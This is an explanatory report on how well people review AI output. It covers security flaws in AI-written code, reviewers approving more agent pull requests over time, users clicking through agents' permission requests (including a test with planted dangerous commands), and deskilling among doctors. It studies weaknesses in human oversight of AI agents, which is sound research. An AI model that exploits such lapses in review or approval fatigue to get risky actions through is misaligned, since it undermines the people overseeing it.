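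People can also do much better on particular examples without learning anything they can use on new ones. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed news headlines and images with an AI system. Their accuracy at telling real from fake rose from about 60% to 90%, but it was back to 60% on new examples without the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month and found that their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. That study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the AI caused the decline. But both results suggest that going through the right answers with a helpful AI does little to teach people how to reach them.

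A general adjustment in confidence may be what carries over. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with feedback on 100 images, then saw an AI system's predictions, and finally took a test without feedback or AI predictions. Participants became less overconfident if the AI had given cautious probabilities, but not if it had given near-certain probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. Accuracy rose by only about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, and the cautious AI gave no clear advantage in telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. Still, people who know how unsure to be can better judge when to ask for a second opinion, even if they can't see the problem themselves.

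Experience with an AI's mistakes on one task may also be a crude guide to its performance on another. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool worked as well for participants as it had in the examples, a try was worth about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, so people lowered their bids by much less than the record justified. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and those who had seen them on complicated ones.

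Updates create a further problem, because a new version of a model may fail in different places. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how developers can retrain or reconfigure a system while a user's understanding of it is still based on the old version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help restore their trust after failures. Restored trust helps review only if the update fixed those failures, and people can't tell whether it did from a notice that omits what changed.

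The reversed condition in the dots experiment suggests how hard relearning could be. Participants had to give up a reasonable belief about what the AI's confidence meant, and 44% failed to replace it in 50 trials with immediate feedback. A reviewer whose old warning signs stopped working after an AI update would probably get much less feedback.

Some lessons from error practice should stay useful longer than others as models are updated. A programmer who has learned that last month's model mishandles dates may have to unlearn it, but one who has learned to test a billing program with a refund can use that test on code from any model or colleague. Trainers therefore have a good reason to base error practice more on the requirements of the work than on the current model's weaknesses.

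## Do developers who use AI assistants let more security flaws through?

A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone misuse a program, for instance to read other customers' data. Code with such a flaw can run, look finished and pass its tests, because tests mostly check intended use. Security flaws are therefore among the hardest silent defects for a reviewer to find.

Two early experiments had conflicting results on whether AI assistants lead people to write less secure code, and newer ones have found no clear difference. But AI models still write code with many security flaws when nobody mentions security, and developers often don't notice that their finished code is insecure.

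### Code that works and is still unsafe

Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant for a function that adds a student's name and age to a database table. The assistant might build the database command by joining pieces of text:

`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

This works if the name is Maria and the age is 20. But only the single quotation marks separate the name from the rest of the command. Someone who types a quotation mark as part of their name can end the name early and add another command, such as one that changes other students' records. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of database commands. The safe version uses a placeholder for each value and sends the name and age separately, so the database never treats them as commands.

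Both versions give the same result for the name Maria, so testing with ordinary names won't reveal the difference. The reviewer has to notice that a stranger's text becomes part of a command.

### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave people this database task and four others, such as encrypting a message. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had students write a shopping-list program. Both teams gave some participants, chosen at random, an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

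| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students (33 with AI, 14 without) | 58, nearly all students (29 with AI, 29 without) |
| Task | Five short security-related problems in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions of one program in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Scoring | Whether each answer was secure | Number of flaws per line of code |
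| Result | Fewer secure answers with AI on four of the five problems | Severe flaws per line at most 10% more common with AI |

On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% (one person out of 14) of those without it. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for people's experience, the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

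People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Those who trusted it less did better. On a task about keeping a program inside one folder, people with secure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 1.5, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure answers, but only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely. People who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write better code, so this doesn't show that distrust made the code safer. People who gave the assistant more detailed instructions also tended to get safer code, and 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had written.

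In the shopping-list experiment, the group with AI had slightly fewer severe flaws per line on average, and the 10% figure is the largest increase consistent with the data. But the AI group also finished more functions. Its compiled functions contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the other group, although the number per function was almost the same (2.2 and 2.1). An employer whose developers produce more code with AI may therefore have more flaws to find, even if the code is no worse.

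The programming language probably explains part of the disagreement. Programmers working in C have to manage the computer's memory themselves, and they make many mistakes doing so with or without AI. Perry and colleagues found no large difference on their C task either. Looking back in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), Sandoval suggests that the high error rate in C may have hidden a difference between the groups, and that the result could reverse for web applications. The tasks also differed. Perry and colleagues chose problems that each contained a well-known security trap and judged whether people avoided it, while flaws per line averages over a whole program.

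### How often current models write flaws

Codex is long outdated. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six recent AI agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They took 150 known vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around each one, and had the agents write it again from a description that did not mention security. They did this at three scales, from single functions to large parts of a project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

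The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the agent, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports files from users. It wrote and ran 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But the code failed all four security tests because it read the files in a way that let them create unexpected objects inside the program. Two other agents read the files more safely and passed all the tests.

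Wu and colleagues chose places where a serious flaw was known to be possible, and favoured difficult ones, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is unsafe. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested and helped write the tests and task descriptions. Qwen ranked in the middle of the six.

Other measurements are lower. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a test in which attackers could exploit about half of the working web backends that AI models wrote. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools. The GitHub figure may be lower partly because many ordinary files do nothing an attacker could exploit, developers may have corrected some of the files, and automated detection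 misses flaws.

None of these figures shows that AI writes worse code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically have no human-written version of the same code for comparison. The vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues used came from existing software, so developers had already let each of them through.

The agents produced working code without memory errors in 34.3% of attempts, but they avoided exposing private information in only 0.7%. A careful programmer can add a memory check by looking at the code alone, but keeping information private also requires knowing who should be allowed to see it, which wasn't in the task descriptions.

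Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared how often five agents wrote working, secure code when the existing code was secure and when it was flawed. Flawed existing code lowered that rate by 25 to 49 percentage points. Telling the agents to follow the project's conventions, as many employers would, increased the drop to between 39 and 55 points. A reviewer who checks whether new code matches the old could easily approve these flaws.

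### What developers notice

The number of flaws that reach users depends on how many the model writes and what share of them the reviewer misses. When a better model writes fewer flaws, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, as with rare targets in visual search, but the total number missed can still fall.

Most researchers examine only the finished code, so they can't fully separate the two. Counting rejected suggestions doesn't solve the problem. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error through the records of 24 students whose final code contained it. Those students had rejected 177 of the 230 AI suggestions that contained the error. Since they all ended up with it anyway, they had presumably rejected many of those suggestions for other reasons or just kept typing.

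A better way is to ask developers whether their finished code is secure and then check it. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The tasks were to set up a secure connection and to connect a program to a Gmail account. Copilot, running GPT-4o, raised the share of working solutions on the Gmail task, the harder of the two, from 45% to 91%.

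No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers had been told that the researchers would assess security. The developers said their solution was insecure in only three cases with Copilot and eight without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Because every solution failed this demanding standard, the experiment can't show whether Copilot changes how often people write fully secure code. It does show that professionals often miss flaws in code they have just finished, whether or not AI helped to write it.

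*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 159 developers built a small web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The average security score of working solutions was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but these differences were not statistically significant. Results differed between kinds of flaw, which the averages do not show.

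| Share of working solutions that... | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| Allowed SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Let one user's text run as code in another's browser | 79% | 75.5% |
| Accepted requests forged by another website | 96% | 94.5% |
| Failed to check users' input properly | 83% | 84% |

There are standard, widely published ways to secure passwords and database commands, and Gemini probably supplied them without being asked. Most developers in every group still handed in code with the last three flaws, so neither Gemini nor the developers' own review had fixed them.

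One reason may be that developers don't bring up security when they ask for code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them code with Gemini. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, and that it then competes with time pressure. The sample is small, but the results suggest that developers who know about a risk don't always act on it.

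### Reminding the developer

A simple reminder about security can make a large difference. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues had 80 freelance developers write the part of a website that stores new users' passwords. They randomly told some to use an AI tool, some to store the passwords securely, and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. They scored each developer's first submission for security from 0 to 7.

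| | Not told to use AI | Told to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to store passwords securely | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Told to store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Of the 40 developers who received the one-sentence security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. But of the 40 who did not receive it, 32 left passwords unprotected in their first submission.

Among developers who received both instructions, those who used AI wrote more secure code than those who didn't. Yardim and colleagues see this as a benefit of AI. But the developers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and six of the seven who didn't follow it also left passwords unprotected at first. Those who didn't use AI may just have paid less attention to the instructions.

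Six developers with unprotected passwords didn't try again when the researchers asked them to. All six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and most of them believed the passwords were already safe, so the reminder didn't help them recognise the flaw.

Warnings about the AI's advice have the same limit. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) set up an imitation of ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated method for protecting passwords. They tested three measures on 76 freelance developers: security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions, and published guidelines. The measures improved security awareness, but 32% of the developers who had been notified about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one, thinking it was secure.

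### Reminding the AI

Developers can also put the reminder in the prompt. Wu and colleagues retested four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three agents and by 1 point for the fourth. The highest share was 46.2%, so even the best agent failed to produce working, secure code on more than half the tasks. The reminder did little to prevent flaws that expose information, perhaps because it didn't specify which information to protect.

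Asking for a security review after the code is written can help too. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of their developers' chats and asked Copilot to improve the code following security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases where the connection could use an outdated security standard, but it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws in the Gmail task. Developers also have to act on the advice. During the experiment, one developer asked Copilot for a security review, received several useful recommendations, and finished the task without following them.

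OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, recommends keeping security instructions in a file that the AI assistant reads every time. This makes sense if developers rarely mention security themselves. It may reduce the number of flaws the model writes, but it does not help a reviewer recognise the ones that remain.

### Scanners and training

Sandoval and colleagues found that automated scanners, which search code for known patterns of weakness, raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws for their study. Three of them instead spent 22 hours reading about 60 short programs together. Those 66 person-hours suggest that thorough security review of large amounts of AI-written code would take a lot of labor. Mousavi and colleagues also had to check their developers' code by hand, because the scanner they tried missed relevant flaws in the connection task and no tool existed for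 the other task.

AI reviewers have had mixed results. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave Copilot's review feature code with known vulnerabilities, and it often missed serious ones, including SQL injection, while commenting on style and spelling. Newer agents seem better. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents recognised flaws they had introduced themselves in 69.9% of reviews, but this figure doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms about sound code. Both studies tested the tools on their own and did not compare the flaws developers let through with and without them.

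No controlled study seems to have compared people trained to review AI-written code for security with an untrained group. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), the report of the GitHub analysis, lists training requirements and review procedures among topics for future research.

The indirect evidence on security training is mixed. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who had taken a security class wrote somewhat more secure code across the five tasks, though the result was just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049). Jost and colleagues found no such benefit from security experience (courses or practical work), but developers who had been programming for more years did write more secure code. Neither team assigned people to take a course. Both also measured the code people produced, so any benefit could have come from better writing or better prompts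 instead of better review.

The pattern of flaws suggests what such training should cover. Models are already fairly good at storing passwords safely, and a reminder makes them better at avoiding memory errors. They do worst when safety depends on an unwritten rule, such as which employees may open a customer's file. A reviewer who knows the business can check whether the code enforces that rule, but has to think of checking, because nothing in the code will look wrong.

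## Does review weaken as AI use becomes routine?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, while people who review AI output at work may do it for months. Records from software projects show that reviewers approve more AI-written code and comment on it less as they gain experience with it. It is unclear whether they also miss more errors, because the code may have improved. The clearest sign of weaker review comes from an experiment in which people caught fewer planted errors later in a session.

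### Reviewers who approve more over time

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project by opening a pull request, which a reviewer approves or sends back. AI coding agents now open pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, with a median of 17 each.

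A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, ask for changes, or just comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

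Approvals rose by half, and comments fell by 22%. Frequent reviewers count for more in these figures, but 52% of reviewers became more approving between the first and second half of their own reviews, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that is probably waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the code.

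Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers weren't just approving shorter changes. The researchers also estimated that a person's approvals depended on how many reviews that person had done and hardly at all on the date. But the two increase together for each person, so they are hard to separate with 17 reviews.

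From January to June, the approval rate rose from 30.7% to about 39% for code written by agents, but fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for code written by people. Reviewers therefore did not become more lenient in general. The kind of work may also have changed, however. If teams increasingly gave simple jobs to agents and kept the difficult ones, approval would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers were as strict as before.

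### Did the code get better?

Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, which is the main gap in the study. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who approves better code more often is doing the job properly. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about the same amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but the same pattern would also appear if all three agents had improved.

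The paper treats the drop in comments as evidence that the rise in approvals does not reflect justified trust, because reviewers who had learned that agents write good code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers comment mainly when they find a problem, so better code would draw fewer comments even under equally close inspection. Reviewers also have less to write when they approve code than when they object to it, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose.

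The approval rate also counts reviews rather than pull requests, so it can rise even if reviewers accept the same share of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice before approving a pull request has approved in one review out of three. If the reviewer comments only once before approving the next, the rate for that pull request is one in two. The increase could mean that the agent needed less correction or that the reviewer asked for less.

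Data on later defects would help settle the question, but *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) points out that most research on agents' code stops once a project accepts it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from roughly the same period and found that the odds of code containing a "security smell", a pattern such as a password written into the program, were 37% lower for agents' code than for human code. This is some reason to think that agents' code deserved approval about as often as people's, but it doesn't show that agents' code was getting better while approvals rose.

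### What happened to the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same reviews, had mixed results. The researchers expected reviewers' comments to become vaguer before their approvals rose, which would have given organisations an early warning.

A second analysis of the same reviews also found the rise in approvals, though it can't show that the rise happens elsewhere. It did not find the decline in the comments. Across 10,104 comments, the latest were as long as the earliest (about 17.5 words), about as varied and technical, and as likely to contain a question or suggested change.

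The order of the changes was also mostly the opposite of what was expected. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how technical the comments were, but there was little sign of the reverse. This pattern held for only one of the qualities the researchers measured, so it is weak evidence about which changes first. But a manager who waits for comments to get worse could easily miss a change in how people review.

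These findings are compatible with the 22% drop in comments that *Habituation at the Gate* found. The follow-up examined only the comments people wrote, so its data leave out reviewers who skimmed a change and approved it without commenting.

Individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but in different ways. A program that used these changes to guess whether a group of comments came from the later half of someone's reviewing did only slightly better than always guessing "later". The follow-up also reports no clear trend in approvals of human-written code, whereas the first paper had reported a fall. Under either finding, general leniency is unlikely to explain the rise.

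### More code for people to review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. It identified AI-written code by traces such as a note that an AI tool had generated it. Many tools leave no trace, so the "no AI trace" group below also contains some AI-written code.

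| Accepted pull requests | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI trace | June 2026, AI trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

AI-written changes apparently went without review mainly in projects that handled many pull requests for the number of people they had. The first row suggests that people skip review more often when AI wrote the code, with a median gap of 8.1 points over the later months, but the busiest projects dominate this row because it counts every pull request equally. The gap disappears in the second row, which gives each project a weight based on its number of core contributors.

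Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so most of the fall came from repositories that were active for only part of it. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume and did not establish how much of their code AI had written.

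Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half, both for pull requests with an AI trace and for those without. The drop is partly due to longer pull requests. The monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without an AI trace and 770 with one. Comments per pull request, calculated from the same totals, fell by only about a quarter.

Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in 2026 than in 2024. Reviewers seem to have spread their attention more thinly over all of it, not just the part that AI had visibly written. AI review tools may also have made some of the comments that people used to make.

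### What developers say about their own checking

Self-reports suggest that routine use affects people differently. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Both times, they asked the engineers whether using an AI assistant meant spending more or less time on tasks such as writing and reviewing code.

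In the second survey, 40% of the 88 engineers who answered both surveys gave a higher rating for time spent reviewing, 23% gave a lower one, and the rest gave the same rating. The average change could be due to chance. One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

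These are impressions, and more time spent reviewing doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors. By the second survey, 82% of the engineers who took both were also using a different combination of assistants, so someone who had become less cautious may have had good reason.

A recorded approval can also hide big differences in how people review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, describes an engineer who had AI agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked what they had found. When asked about having read and understood every changed line, the engineer answered 3 on a five-point scale. The project's records would look the same whether the engineer had studied every line or none.

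### Permission to act

Coding agents also request permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. These requests need review because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it work without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does after one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

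Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the company also gives other possible explanations. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, so some may just be changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions may have started out different from those who stopped earlier.

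Interruptions are a poor measure of error catching. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), but in another 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

Anthropic's later announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and the rejection rate for plans shows that the same tool's users can be quite demanding when they have a whole plan to consider.

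A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more permission requests.

Because the dangerous command was a seeded error, the test gives a catch rate, which approval records can't. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous request at random, so the people who saw it late may have been faster or less careful workers. Anthropic also published the results to explain why an automated check was replacing manual approval as the default, which gave it a reason to emphasise how poorly people did.

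In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, so people can evidently keep reviewing code carefully while neglecting to review actions.

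In the same survey, developers approved agents' actions without close review more often if they knew of security or privacy problems with agents. This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and get more approval requests. Still, knowing about the risk was not enough to make developers check the actions closely.

### Trust, workload or habit

There are three main explanations for why people approve more and comment less. Their trust may be justified because AI output has improved. They may have too much to review. Or they may have become habituated, so they no longer give each request or pull request their full attention.

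There is evidence that trust in AI is justified. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Part of this drop came from people using the tool for other work, such as data analysis and writing. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

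People who know more about a task delegate more of it. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice, and the expert sessions succeeded more often. Claude rated both the expertise and the success, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who leave more to an agent aren't necessarily being careless.

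The workload explanation is consistent with the longer waits for review, the growth in code per contributor, and the older finding that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. On its own, however, it doesn't explain why reviewers became more approving of agents' code but not of people's. Yu and colleagues also found no clear link between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

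The planted commands provide the best evidence for habituation, because they were dangerous however good the model was, and the model did not improve during a session. Tiredness could have the same effect, and so could the rarity of dangerous commands, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People therefore seem likely to become somewhat less attentive when they approve long series of similar requests. For pull requests, justified trust is still a serious possibility, and all three explanations may be partly right. To separate them, researchers would have to plant defects both early and late in a reviewer's months of work.

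### When less checking makes sense

Even if people are checking less, they may be right to. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

error probability × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

The cost of a check includes the reviewer's time and the good output that the reviewer rejects. Suppose a check costs $15 and an undetected error costs $1,000. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of $60 and is well worth making. If only 1% are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of $3 and isn't worth making.

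With the second set of figures, however, the check is worth its cost once an error costs more than $5,000. So a person could reasonably skip checks on small changes to a private website, but not on commands that could delete a company's customer records. It is hard to tell from a single approval rate for both kinds of work whether people are checking the right things.

The rule also shows why habituation is wasteful. Someone who clicks through every request still interrupts their work but prevents very little harm. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 5%, each check prevents one-twelfth as much loss. Checking fewer outputs more carefully may then be better, especially if the reviewer can tell which could do the most damage.

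The total number of errors that get through review also depends on how many outputs there are. In this invented example, the AI system improves while review gets worse, and then people use the system more.

| | Outputs | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first: 10% wrong, 60% caught | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Later: 1% wrong, 30% caught | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Later, with ten times the output | 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

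As with rare targets in visual search, the second row shows a lower catch rate but fewer missed errors. In the third row, the system is just as accurate, but 70 errors get through because there is much more output.

With these figures, the improvement in the system outweighs the weaker review until output reaches almost six times its original level. If output grew by 183%, as it did for regular contributors to the AI projects, about 20 errors would get through, half as many as at first. At ten times the original output, 70 errors would get through. Reviewers who still caught 60% of errors would miss 40, so the decline in their checking accounts for the other 30.

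## Does relying on AI wear away the skill that review needs?

Reviewers may stop looking closely after clicking through hundreds of approval requests. They can also look closely and still miss an error because they no longer know enough to recognise it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much.

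The worry is that relying on AI makes people worse at review over time, even if they pay as much attention as before. Reviewing a piece of work draws on the skill of doing it. People keep that skill through practice, and AI takes much of the practice away. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators in 1983.

A rough formula separates skill from attention:

catch rate = chance of examining the faulty part × chance of recognising the fault

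Deskilling affects whether reviewers recognise a fault, while habituation mainly affects how often they examine the faulty part of an output. For example, a reviewer who examines the faulty part 80% of the time and recognises the fault in 75% of those cases catches 60% of faults. If fading skill lowers recognition to 50%, the catch rate falls to 40% with no change in attention.

There is good evidence that skill helps reviewers, and that people can learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker, and hardly anyone has measured whether their review gets worse as a result.

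### Does skill protect reviewers?

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first 10 were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

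| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of these mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups did about equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI gets right would therefore see almost no benefit from experience.

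These figures compare readings of mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings with and without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the others, the advice caused only part of the drop. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Experts were less swayed by AI errors in an experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed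 at 19.

Each group had only three readers, so this doesn't establish that experts are immune. The kind of advice may also have helped them, because a mark on a particular vessel shows an expert where to look and is easier to check than a suggested category for a whole mammogram. Some of the false marks were also on unusual but harmless vessel shapes that an expert might know.

Skilled people can also fail to use the skill they have. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they typically found 71% on their own but only 39% with AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. Still, the readers could recognise most of these cancers without AI, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they missed so many when they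 used it.

Good review therefore seems to require skill, but skill alone is not enough. Among the programmers who looked for silent defects, those with advanced Python skills fixed far more defects than beginners did but still missed many.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill from relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The doctor must judge each mark and look for polyps the AI missed, so finding polyps unaided is part of reviewing the AI's output.

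*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The margin of error for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

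AI use may not have caused the 6-point drop, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. If AI use did cause it, the drop would be alarming, because the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Detection may have dropped because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because busier doctors hurried. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

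Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, including one of 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed.

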